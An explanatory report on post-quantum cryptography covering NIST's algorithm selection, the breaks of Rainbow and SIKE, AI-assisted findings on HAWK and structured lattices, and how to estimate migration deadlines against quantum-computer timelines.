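Knowing about the threat was not enough to produce much organised work. Everyone in cryptography could read Shor's result from 1994, but the first workshop on post-quantum cryptography came in 2006 and the first NIST project in 2012. The pace picked up only when improvements in quantum hardware made the threat look like an engineering problem.

Large grants explain even less about how the field began. PQCrypto had met five times before the EU issued its call in 2014. Many participants must have had university salaries and ordinary research grants, though, and the Leuven workshop offered stipends to European students. Dedicated funding probably sped up the work after 2014, because it paid for software and speed comparisons, which academics have little reason to produce unpaid. The NSA's announcement came later still, after ETSI had held two workshops and NIST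 one.

Researchers probably developed most of the mathematics because it interested them. Chen and colleagues say that lattices attracted researchers partly because they made new things possible, such as fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Cryptographers would have studied that even without a quantum threat. Y2K had no comparable attraction, because writing years with four digits offered academics little to research. Progress after Bemer's 1971 warning therefore depended on managers, while mathematicians kept improving post-quantum methods after 1994 even though few customers wanted them.

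The quantum threat was the only strong reason to replace RSA and elliptic curves everywhere, since both worked well and were more efficient than the alternatives. Without that threat, curiosity would not have led to a government standard. NIST received more than 80 candidates within a year of asking for them, according to *Identifying Research Challenges in Post Quantum Cryptography Migration and Cryptographic Agility* (Ott and Peikert, 2019). Few teams could have invented and tested a new method in that time. A similar call in 1995 would have drawn the methods of Merkle and McEliece, some multivariate systems and little else.

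## How NIST chose the new algorithms, and how they have held up

NIST had received 82 submissions by the deadline of 30 November 2017. It chose four in July 2022 and published standards for three of those in August 2024. In the years between, anyone could try to break the candidates. NIST depended on those attempts because nobody could prove the methods secure. It acknowledged in its *Third Round Status Report* that it could not have chosen without the outside researchers who analysed the candidates.

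### Rules of the selection

Each team had to submit a full description of its method, working code, an estimate of how much work the best attack would take, and a statement about patents. NIST set aside 13 submissions that did not meet its requirements and published the other 69. It gave the most weight to security, followed by performance (speed and the size of keys and signatures), and then other characteristics, such as how easily a programmer could implement the method without mistakes.

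NIST defined security by comparison with the cipher AES. Breaking a method had to be at least as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key at the lowest level and a 256-bit key at the highest.

The competing teams did much of the attacking themselves. A designer who broke a rival's method removed a competitor and earned a publication. Teams could change their designs between rounds in response to attacks, but for the last round before its choice, NIST expected only minor changes to the seven leading candidates. Researchers would have had to test a redesigned method against attacks again.

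The field shrank as follows, according to NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) and the agency's later announcements.

| Date | Step | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Submissions received | 82 |
| December 2017 | First round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 (7 finalists and 8 alternates) |
| July 2022 | Chosen for standards | 4 |
| July 2022 | Kept for a fourth round | 4 |
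| March 2025 | Chosen from the fourth round | 1 |

### The standards

NIST (2024) published its first three post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024 and encouraged administrators to start using them as soon as possible. ML-KEM, for key establishment, was submitted as Kyber, and ML-DSA, for signatures, as Dilithium. SLH-DSA, also for signatures, descends from SPHINCS, the hash-based design that needs no record of used keys.

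| Method | Use | Family | Size in the smallest version | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Key establishment | Lattice | Public key of 800 bytes | Standard since August 2024 |
| ML-DSA | Signatures | Lattice | Signature of 2,420 bytes | Standard since August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash | Signature of 7,856 bytes | Standard since August 2024 |
| FN-DSA | Signatures | Lattice | Signature of 666 bytes | Chosen in 2022, not finished |
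| HQC | Key establishment | Code | Public key of about 2,200 bytes | Chosen in 2025, not finished |

FN-DSA, originally called Falcon, has the shortest signatures of the three lattice and hash methods but is the hardest to implement. Signing uses floating-point numbers, which processors round, and careless handling of the rounding can leak information about the private key. In September 2025, NIST's Ray Perlner described the draft standard as "basically written, awaiting approval" in his slides *FIPS 206 Status Update*. NIST had sent it for approval on 28 August, according to DigiCert (2025), which sells digital certificates. NIST had still not published it a year later, according to wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*. In *FN-DSA for JOSE and COSE*, Prorock, Steele and Tschofenig (2025) expected the final standard in late 2026 or early 2027.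 That now looks optimistic, since the first three standards took a year to go from public draft to final text.

NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM because it is based on error-correcting codes, so a discovery about lattices should not affect it. NIST passed over Classic McEliece, an updated version of the 1978 method, mainly because its public keys are very large. NIST planned to finish the HQC standard in 2027. Until then, ML-KEM is the only method for general key establishment that NIST has both chosen and standardised.

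### Rainbow

Rainbow, a multivariate method that Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt had published in 2005, was one of the three signature finalists of July 2020. Its signatures were as short as 64 bytes, but its public keys were about 150 kilobytes. In October 2020 Ward Beullens, a Belgian cryptographer, found an attack that showed Rainbow was weaker than its designers had claimed, though the attack was still far too slow to carry out. His February 2022 paper, *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, described another attack. His program took an average of 53 hours to recover the private key of the smallest second-round version of Rainbow.

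The public key of that version consists of 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns, in an arithmetic with only 16 different numbers. To sign a message, one has to find values for the unknowns that give a required set of results. The signer can do this quickly because she knows certain secret directions in which the equations behave simply. Beullens picked a random set of 96 values and derived 64 ordinary linear equations from it. These fix 64 of the unknowns in terms of the others, which leaves

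96 − 64 = 32

unknowns to find. About once in 16 tries, one of the secret directions satisfies the linear equations. The 64 quadratic equations are then enough to find it among the remaining possibilities, and the rest of the private key follows easily. If a try fails, the program starts again with new random values.

The attack needed no special hardware and used mostly old mathematics, so somebody could have found it in 2005. Rainbow's designers could have lengthened the keys in response, but that would have removed much of the method's appeal, and NIST did not choose Rainbow.

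Beullens had earlier helped to design LUOV, another multivariate signature, which reached the second round of the contest before Ding and colleagues broke it. According to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, both men now belong to the team behind UOV, the older and simpler method on which Rainbow was built.

### SIKE

SIKE was an alternate in the third round, and on 5 July 2022 NIST moved it into the fourth as a possible addition to the standards. Its appeal was its small keys, which took up only 330 bytes in the smallest version. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted an attack that recovered a private key of the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Breaking the strongest version took less than a day.

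SIKE belonged to the isogeny family. Two parties start from the same public elliptic curve, and each follows a secret path of isogenies to another curve and publishes that curve. Each then repeats their own path from the other's curve, and both arrive at equivalent curves, from which they compute the key. So that the other party can repeat their path, each must also publish where their own secret path takes two agreed points.

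Those extra points were the weakness. Castryck and Decru used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997 to test a guess about one part of the path. They glued two curves into a two-dimensional surface, which comes apart again in a particular way only if the guess is right. One party's path in the smallest version has 137 steps with three choices at each. There are

3¹³⁷ ≈ 2²¹⁷

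possible paths, but someone who can check each step separately needs at most about 3 × 137 = 411 tests.

Cryptographers had studied SIKE's design since 2011, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version. The attack relied on Kani's theorem, which was older than the design, but few people knew both the theorem's mathematics and isogeny cryptography well enough to connect them. The attack used extra points that SIKE revealed, and it did not solve the general problem of finding an isogeny between two curves. SQIsign, an isogeny signature that does not reveal such points, is still a candidate, and its designers have since used Kani's theorem to make it faster.

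### What a hurried choice would have standardised

If NIST had chosen in July 2020, Rainbow might well have become a standard. The other two signature finalists, Dilithium and Falcon, both relied on lattices, and NIST wanted variety. Rainbow's large keys counted against it, but it was the obvious backup if someone found a weakness in lattice-based schemes. NIST probably would not have selected SIKE in 2020, because it considered SIKE too new.

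NIST was still considering 15 methods in July 2020, after two and a half years of public attempts to break them. In 2022, researchers broke at least two of these, Rainbow and SIKE, using ordinary computers. Adopting either would have been worse than keeping the existing algorithms. Anyone with a laptop could have forged signatures on software that relied on the smallest Rainbow keys. Anyone who had recorded traffic protected only by SIKE could have read it, while the same traffic protected by RSA would have stayed safe until someone built a quantum computer able to break RSA. A bad Y2K repair rarely did harm on this scale, because it usually produced a visible error and affected one organisation's systems.

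A hybrid, which combines two methods so that an attacker must break both, would have limited the damage. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, they combined it with an elliptic curve, so the 2022 attack does not expose those connections.

All four of the methods NIST chose in 2022 were among the 2017 submissions, so with luck NIST could have picked them at once. The years of attack changed the winners little, but gave people better reasons to prefer them to Rainbow. NIST could have moved quickly without luck by standardising the two methods from the 1970s, as Lange had wanted. Both are still unbroken. In 2020 NIST approved hash-based signatures that require the signer to keep track of used keys, but it did nothing similar for encryption.

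### The extra signature round

In September 2022, two months after choosing its first algorithms, NIST asked for more signature methods. Two of the three signatures it had chosen relied on lattices, and the third was large and slow. NIST wanted different mathematics, shorter signatures and faster checking, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026). NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2022) lists 40 accepted submissions in July 2023 and 14 remaining in October 2024. NIST kept nine in May 2026 and expected the next round to take about two years, according to its announcement, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

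Eleven weeks later, eight of the nine remained. The designers of HAWK, the only lattice method among them, had withdrawn it after Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview discovered a hidden symmetry in its lattice. People supplied the direction, the computing power and much of the checking, but the model largely did the research itself, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Anthropic had previously used the model to find programming errors in cryptographic software, but this flaw was in the mathematics, so better programming could not remove it. The attack effectively halved the length of HAWK's secret key, according to Keyfactor, a security vendor. Halving a key's length reduces the number of possible keys to its square root, and Grover's algorithm reduces the number of guesses needed for symmetric keys by the same amount.

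No deployed product had to change, so the public process worked. But HAWK had been open to attack for three years, and human experts had missed the symmetry through two rounds of review. The blog Live in the Future reports that the search took 60 hours and cost $100,000. These figures are second-hand, but if they are roughly right, an AI company found the flaw for less than it costs to employ one cryptographer for a year.

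### Two alarms about lattices

The attack on HAWK used a peculiarity of that method and did not carry over to the standards. Two announcements about lattices in general caused more alarm. In one, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems closely related to those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Cryptographers spent a week in April 2024 trying to make sense of Chen's paper, according to *An inconvenient truth about modern cryptography*, a post by Caute_cautim on a forum for security professionals. Readers then found an error that Chen could not repair.

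Another claim appeared on 31 July 2026, when *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) described a fast quantum method for a problem about hidden patterns. Earlier work had shown that such a method would also solve learning with errors, the problem on which ML-KEM is based. Daniel Simon's reputation was a good reason to take the draft seriously, since his quantum algorithm from the 1990s had helped inspire Shor's. Keyfactor reports that about two weeks later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that his argument could not lead to an efficient solution. Simon posted a revised version in October, but the three have not withdrawn their proof.

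Both claims would have been devastating if correct, and specialists answered them within days or weeks. The quick response is mildly reassuring because it shows that capable people check such claims at once, but it is not evidence that no fast attack exists.

### Lattices with a pattern

The result that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 has survived its first review. It concerns a shortcut that makes lattice methods efficient.

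In the toy version of learning with errors, the owner of the secret chose every coefficient at random. ML-KEM chooses only the first row of a block at random. Each later row moves the numbers one place to the right, and the number that drops off the end comes back at the front with its sign reversed:

4, 7, 1, 9

−9, 4, 7, 1

−1, −9, 4, 7

−7, −1, −9, 4

The real blocks have 256 rows, and the middle version of ML-KEM arranges nine of them in a three-by-three square. The square has 768 × 768 = 589,824 coefficients, but a program has to generate only 9 × 256 = 2,304 random ones. The size of a block, 256, is the degree, and the number of blocks along each side, three, is the rank. Mathematicians call lattices built from such blocks structured lattices.

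A structure that helps the user might also help an attacker. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), where Bernstein publishes, quoted Kyber's designers as saying that the best known attacks did not use its structure. They had therefore estimated Kyber's security as though the structure were absent. Bernstein objected that people were overlooking part of what an attacker could exploit. He was not neutral, as he had helped design a rival method that avoided this structure. The evidence at the time favoured Kyber's designers. PQShield (2026), a company that sells post-quantum products, evaluated ML-KEM and found that attacks using the structure did no better than general ones at the ranks in use.

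Anthropic's unreleased Claude models have now found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers two weeks later. Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a 21-member panel from universities and industry that had just formed to assess such discoveries.

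### What "asymptotic" means

The new attack is faster than earlier ones only in an asymptotic sense, which means that it wins once the problem is large enough. How large that is can make all the difference. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group gives the number of steps, for a fixed rank and leaving out less important factors, as

*n*^(*c* log *n*),

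where *n* is the degree and *c* is a constant that depends on the rank. Such growth is called quasi-polynomial. It is faster than any fixed power of *n*, but much slower than the exponential growth of the older attacks.

Suppose an older attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps, *c* is 20 and the logarithm is to base 2. These numbers are invented to show how the comparison can reverse.

| Degree *n* | Older attack | New attack |
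|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

In this example, the new attack overtakes the older one at a size between 4,096 and 8,192, where both are far too slow to be practical. At 256, the size in use, the new attack is much worse than the older one.

The real attack is at least as impractical. CIRG calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM or ML-DSA, and it calls the number required "galactic". Stronger versions of ML-KEM also raise the rank from two to four but keep the degree at 256, so real keys do not move down the table as they get stronger.

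CIRG nevertheless expects someone to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether the improvements will reach the sizes in use. Rainbow is a discouraging precedent, since an attack on it went from impractical to running on a laptop in only sixteen months. But Beullens started from an attack that was too slow by a far smaller margin. Anthropic looked for a practical version and concluded that its method could not become one, though it is now somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run.

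Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern. Three papers in the same batch strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions separate work that attacks structured lattices with ordinary computers, using OpenAI's recent refutation of a conjecture about hard logic problems. That attack, too, is only slightly faster than exponential and so far matters only in theory.

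### Why reviewers still advise migration

Doubt about ML-KEM is no reason to stay with RSA or elliptic curves. CIRG points out that a quantum computer could break those older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), Keegan Ryan, a cryptographer at the security company Trail of Bits, advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for the moment. He thought a mistake in a hurried change was more likely to expose their data than the new attack. He advised those still planning to adopt the standards to wait for guidance, which he expected to take weeks or months. It came within days, on 3 December, when NIST wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. NIST also wanted cryptographers to revisit their projections promptly, because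 AI was becoming so good at analysis. The day before, eight companies had backed the government's call for faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They included Anthropic, whose models had found the attack. Much of this urgency comes from separate weaknesses in older cryptography, and not from the lattice papers alone.

CIRG advises organisations to use the highest security level each application can support, which adds little overhead for most programs. It also recommends hybrids of methods with different mathematical foundations. Combining ML-KEM with an elliptic curve protects against a failure like SIKE's, in which an ordinary computer breaks the newer method. It does not protect against a quantum attack on lattices, because any machine that could run one could also break the curve. Protecting against that attack requires combining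 ML-KEM with a method such as HQC or McEliece.

The group most strongly recommends that NIST and other bodies standardise more methods of different designs, even less efficient ones. One possibility is FrodoKEM, which NIST dropped in 2022 and which uses lattices without the pattern. Its smallest public key is 9,616 bytes, twelve times as long as ML-KEM's. That seemed a serious drawback in 2022, when nobody knew how to exploit the pattern. But a browser can download 9,616 bytes in a fraction of a second, and crypto-agility is of little use to an organisation that has no finished standard to switch to.

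### Where the eight years went

From the final call in December 2016 to the first standards took seven years and eight months.

| Stage | Length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Call to submission deadline | 11 months | Teams finished their designs |
| Submission deadline to choice | 55 months | Researchers attacked and compared the candidates |
| Choice to standards | 25 months | NIST wrote drafts, took comments and corrected the text |

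The last stage would have been the easiest to shorten with more staff. NIST took 13 months to publish drafts of methods that their designers had already described in detail, and almost nine more to finish the text after comments closed. It also had to negotiate with the holders of patents that might cover Kyber, which it could have done earlier with more lawyers and a budget for licences. With those resources, completing the whole stage in a year seems realistic. FN-DSA is a clearer case of avoidable delay, since its draft spent at least a year waiting for approval.

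Some of the 55 months also went on work that money can buy, such as writing fast code and measuring it on different processors. Successful attacks are harder to buy. As far as anyone can tell, Microsoft's prize did not speed up the break of SIKE, and Beullens needed an idea more than a bigger computer. More grants for cryptanalysis, the attempt to break cryptographic methods, would have let more people look for such ideas, making an early break more likely but not guaranteeing one by a given date. If NIST had cut the third round from two years to one, it would have chosen before Beullens published the attack that broke Rainbow.

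AI may change this calculation. A model found the symmetry in HAWK that people had missed for three years. A company can also run many copies of a model at once, whereas few people understand both isogenies and Kani's theorem. If such models had existed in 2017, NIST could perhaps have eliminated Rainbow and SIKE in the first round. When a model finds no weakness, the result is harder to interpret, because outsiders seldom know how thorough the search was. CIRG has therefore asked AI companies to publish their failed searches too, including what they tried, which cryptographic methods withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

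## Estimating when a quantum computer will break encryption, and when to start

NIST's August 2024 standards gave organisations quantum-resistant algorithms to migrate to. How soon an organisation has to finish depends on how long its data must stay secret, how long the work takes and when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, combined the three quantities in a simple rule. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years that migration takes, and *z* the number of years until a CRQC exists. Until the migration ends, the organisation keeps sending data that an eavesdropper can record and decrypt later. The last of this data goes out in year *y* and has to stay secret until year *x* + *y*. Some data is therefore exposed too early if

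*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration takes 7 years and a CRQC is 12 years away. The hospital sends its last vulnerable record in year 7. That record should stay secret until year 17, but an attacker can read it from year 12. A record sent in year 2 stops being sensitive when the CRQC arrives, so the exposed records are those sent between year 2 and year 7. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would have to finish migrating by year 2, so it should have started five years ago.

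The rule treats every system as vulnerable until the last day of the migration. In practice, the hospital could upgrade the connections that carry patient records in the first two years and leave the heating controls until year 7 without exposing any records. The rule is therefore more useful when applied to one type of data at a time than to a whole organisation.

If *x* alone is greater than *z*, no migration is fast enough. For example, if records must stay secret for 30 years (*x*) and a CRQC is 12 years away (*z*), any that an eavesdropper copied in the past 18 years will become readable too early.

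For signatures, *x* is roughly zero, because an attacker cannot use a forgery before being able to make one. The danger condition becomes *y* > *z*, and a seven-year migration finishes five years before a machine that arrives in year 12. Products whose keys cannot be replaced can make the migration longer. Suppose a car checks its software updates against a public key that nobody can change after the car leaves the factory. If the manufacturer sells such cars until year 7 and they stay on the road for 15 years, the migration does not end until year 22.

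Cryptocurrencies have an even worse case. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1.7 million bitcoin in an old type of address that displays the public key. An owner who still has the private key can move the coins to a safer address, but nobody can move coins whose key is lost, so *y* is infinite for those coins.

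The rule applies to any break, quantum or not. If the discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 concerns 256-bit elliptic curves, as Valsorda suspects, *z* for those curves is the time until an attacker finds the same method.

### When nobody knows *z*

An organisation that plans around its best guess for *z* has no protection if the machine comes early. It can instead decide on the largest risk it will accept, *p*, and finish early enough that

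P(*Z* < *x* + *y*) ≤ *p*.

Here *Z* is the uncertain arrival time of a CRQC, and the left-hand side is the probability that it arrives while some of the data still has to be secret. The following distribution is invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Years from now | Chance that a CRQC exists by then (invented) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 7 | 12% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 12 | 40% |
| 14 | 50% |
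| 17 | 65% |

In the first case, signatures, migration takes seven years. Two planners using the same forecast can arrive at starting dates nine years apart. One uses the middle of the distribution as a best guess, sets *z* to 14, and concludes that the work can wait another seven years. The other accepts a risk of at most 5%, so has to finish by year 5 and should have started two years ago.

The organisation can't keep the chance of exposure within its 5% limit for data that must stay secret for ten years. A message sent today already has a 30% chance of exposure, and the last one sent before a seven-year migration ends has a 65% chance. Finishing the migration in two years would lower the 65% to 40%. The organisation can still reduce the damage by moving this data first.

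The limit should depend on what a failure would cost. Suppose forged signatures would cost a company $100 million if a CRQC arrived before the company finished preparing. Finishing in five years instead of seven would cut the chance of this from 12% to 5%, and so reduce the expected loss by $7 million. Hurrying makes sense if it costs less than that, including the cost of any mistakes caused by rushing.

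### What experts expect

The best-known source for a real distribution is an annual survey published by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies financial risk. For the newest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (dated March 2026), Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it was that somebody would build, within each of several periods, a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit RSA number in 24 hours. The experts chose from ranges of probability, the middle one being 30% to 70%. Mosca and Piani averaged the answers twice, once using values towards the bottom of each range and once using values towards the top.

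| Period | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 28% | 49% |
| Within 15 years | 51% | 70% |

The gap between 28% and 49% comes from the width of the ranges. The experts disagreed much more than that. Six of the 26 put the chance within ten years above 70%, and seven put it at 5% or less, according to Ivezic's (2026) review of the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*.

A year earlier, the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) had reported 19% to 34% for ten years. Some of the 15-point rise in the high reading would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because the ten-year window now ends a year later. In the new survey, the high reading rises by 21 points between year 10 and year 15, or about four points a year. The panel also shrank from 32 experts to 26. In the extreme case where the six missing experts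 had all answered close to zero in 2024, their absence alone would have raised the average from 34% to about 42%. The rise is therefore better evidence that opinion has moved towards an earlier date than of how far it has moved.

Opinion has also moved toward later dates. Ivezic notes that the surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than the newest one does.

The survey has other weaknesses. No respondent was based in China, and the answers predate several important results of early 2026. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca and Piani both work for evolutionQ, which sells products for the migration. They therefore stand to gain from alarming estimates, but the estimates came from the respondents, who included Peter Shor. Ivezic, who runs a consultancy in the same business, would rather track measurable engineering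 progress than opinions.

Others have tried to calculate a date from assumptions about progress. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (Grover, Haile and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the risk to RSA passes 50% between 2030 and 2032. Its model assumes that hardware improves exponentially, and that software does too once AI becomes capable enough. The result depends mostly on those assumptions, and all five researchers have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant products. The model is useful mainly because readers can change the number attached to each assumption. The survey's readings place the 50% point later, between about 2036 and 2041.

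### Fewer qubits for the same attack

Researchers can also calculate how large a quantum computer an attack would need. This resource estimate shows how far current hardware is from that size, but it doesn't give a date.

A good qubit today makes about one error in a thousand operations. If every operation has to succeed, a calculation of 1,000 steps comes out right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 tries. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of steps, so engineers plan to spread each *logical qubit*, the reliable unit the algorithm works with, over hundreds or thousands of *physical qubits* and keep checking these for errors.

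Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in eight hours. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, an error rate of 0.1% and a round of error checks every microsecond. Under the same hardware assumptions, Gidney (2025) reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits, though the attack would take most of a week.

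The largest change was in the arithmetic. Shor's algorithm multiplies numbers as long as the one it is factoring, so people had assumed that factoring a 2,048-bit number needs at least 2,048 logical qubits. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to work with small remainders instead. For example, to multiply 8 by 9, first divide both by 7. The remainders are 1 and 2, and their product is 2. Divided by 11, the two numbers leave 8 and 9, whose product leaves 6. The answer must be 72, because it is the only number below 77 that leaves 2 when divided by 7 and 6 when divided by 11. A quantum computer can handle one small divisor at a time, reusing the same few qubits for each. It adds each contribution to a running total and needs to keep only the total's leading digits, which take 33 bits in Gidney's version.

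The original method saved qubits but took about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that account for most of the running time, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 estimate. Gidney reduced the number to 6.5 billion. He also packed idle qubits more tightly and used a more efficient way to prepare the special quantum states that Toffoli gates consume. His estimate is just under 900,000 qubits, which he rounds up to a million.

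| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

Much of the gain comes from using fewer qubits for longer. Twenty million qubits running for eight hours use 160 million qubit-hours. Gidney's machine needs about nine runs of twelve hours each, or roughly five days allowing for failed runs, and uses about 107 million qubit-hours. An attacker who already owned a huge machine would gain little. But the first CRQC will probably be barely large enough, so *z* depends more on the number of qubits than on the running time.

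Gidney saw no way to cut the number tenfold again under the same hardware assumptions. He did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but still wanted organisations to start retiring vulnerable systems in that year because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

### Elliptic curves fall first

Elliptic curves have shorter keys than RSA, so a smaller quantum computer can break them. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve. One version of their attack uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates, about a ninetieth as many gates as Gidney needs for RSA. At 15 microseconds a gate, this takes

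70,000,000 × 0.000015 seconds = 1,050 seconds,

or about 18 minutes. Another version uses 1,200 logical qubits and takes 23 minutes. An attacker could run the first half of the calculation before seeing the victim's public key, which leaves about 9 minutes for the rest in the faster version. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes forge a competing payment in time.

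Babbush and colleagues describe their figure as a nearly twentyfold reduction from an earlier estimate of 9 million qubits. That estimate was for a machine that computes with light, though, so the two figures are less comparable than Gidney's pair. Babbush's team puts the improvement in the attack itself at roughly tenfold, counting both space and time.

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), a second paper from the same month, by researchers at the company Oratomic, gives a much lower estimate by assuming different hardware. Its qubits are single atoms that the machine can move during the calculation. The machine can therefore bring any two qubits together, which permits error-correcting codes that pack more logical qubits into the same number of atoms. The paper estimates that 10,000 atoms are enough to run Shor's algorithm at a useful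 size, and that 26,000 could break a 256-bit curve in a few days. Breaking RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred times as long.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Fixed grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same grid |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | A similar grid |
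| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | A few days | Movable atoms |

Only the difference between the first two rows comes entirely from better algorithms and error correction. The target changes between the second and third rows, and the machine changes between the third and fourth. Reading the qubit column as a single trend would therefore greatly overstate the progress, by suggesting that attacks became almost 800 times easier in seven years.

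The low qubit counts estimated for exotic hardware may also be harder to achieve than they look. Babbush and colleagues discuss a design that could break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 qubits. Each qubit would need links to ten others, some of them far away on the chip, and the attack would take almost a month. They think half a million qubits on a simple grid may well be easier to build.

### How far the hardware has come

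Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. The attack that Babbush and colleagues describe would need nearly 5,000 times as many.

The most important recent progress has been in error rates, which qubit counts don't measure. Once error rates are low enough for error correction to work, enlarging the error-correcting code makes the logical qubit more reliable. Google showed that a logical qubit on its Willow chip could last more than twice as long as the chip's best physical qubit. In a December 2025 post, *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that several types of machine now perform two-qubit operations with more than 99.9% accuracy. That means an error rate below 0.1%, about the rate that both Gidney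 and Babbush et al. assume. Engineers still have to keep error rates that low while building machines with thousands of times more qubits.

Babbush and colleagues expect progress to come in jumps, as teams overcome each obstacle to scaling. If they are right, extending a steady trend in the number of qubits would be a poor way to estimate *z*, and small code-breaking demonstrations might give little warning.

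Researchers may also publish less from now on. Babbush and colleagues published their totals but withheld the design of the attack. To support the totals, they released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they have a working design for the step that needs the most computation but reveals almost nothing about how it works. Aaronson compares this to March 1940, when the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and sent the result to the military instead of a journal. He thinks researchers will at some point stop publishing estimates for code-breaking too, and perhaps already have. If so, the published figures will increasingly overstate what an attacker needs.

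### Valsorda's bet

The two papers of March 2026 changed Filippo Valsorda's mind. He had been drafting an article that advised people to upgrade key establishment immediately but take their time over signatures. Instead he published *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026), arguing for replacing both by 2029, the target Google had just adopted.

Valsorda says he can't judge the physics. He thinks people who want to wait should ask themselves, "are you 100% sure a CRQC will NOT exist in 2030?", rather than whether one definitely will, as they tend to do. Some serious experts consider it possible, and someone outside the field has no basis for overruling them and putting the chance below 1%. His argument holds even if a CRQC will most likely not appear in our lifetimes, because users expect much better than even odds that their data is safe.

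In the terms used above, Valsorda sets *p* at 1% or lower and asks only whether the chance of a CRQC by 2030 exceeds it. The evidence supports his view that it does. In the 2024 survey, the high reading for the chance of a CRQC within five years was about 14%. In April 2026, Aaronson reported in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* that some of the hardware experts he trusts most thought a code-breaking machine ought to be possible by around 2029. He added that they might be too optimistic and that he was "not a timing guy". He has also said that anyone who is nearly certain of such a machine within three to five years is overconfident. This evidence is compatible with a probability well under one half, but not with one under 1%.

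Deciding what to do about a risk of a few per cent is harder. Valsorda compares it with the standards of his profession, where a reviewer once objected to an attack that had one chance in 537 million of succeeding. But cryptographers can usually make an attack that unlikely by lengthening a key slightly, which takes little extra effort. Bringing a migration forward by six years is expensive, and the hurry makes engineers more likely to make mistakes.

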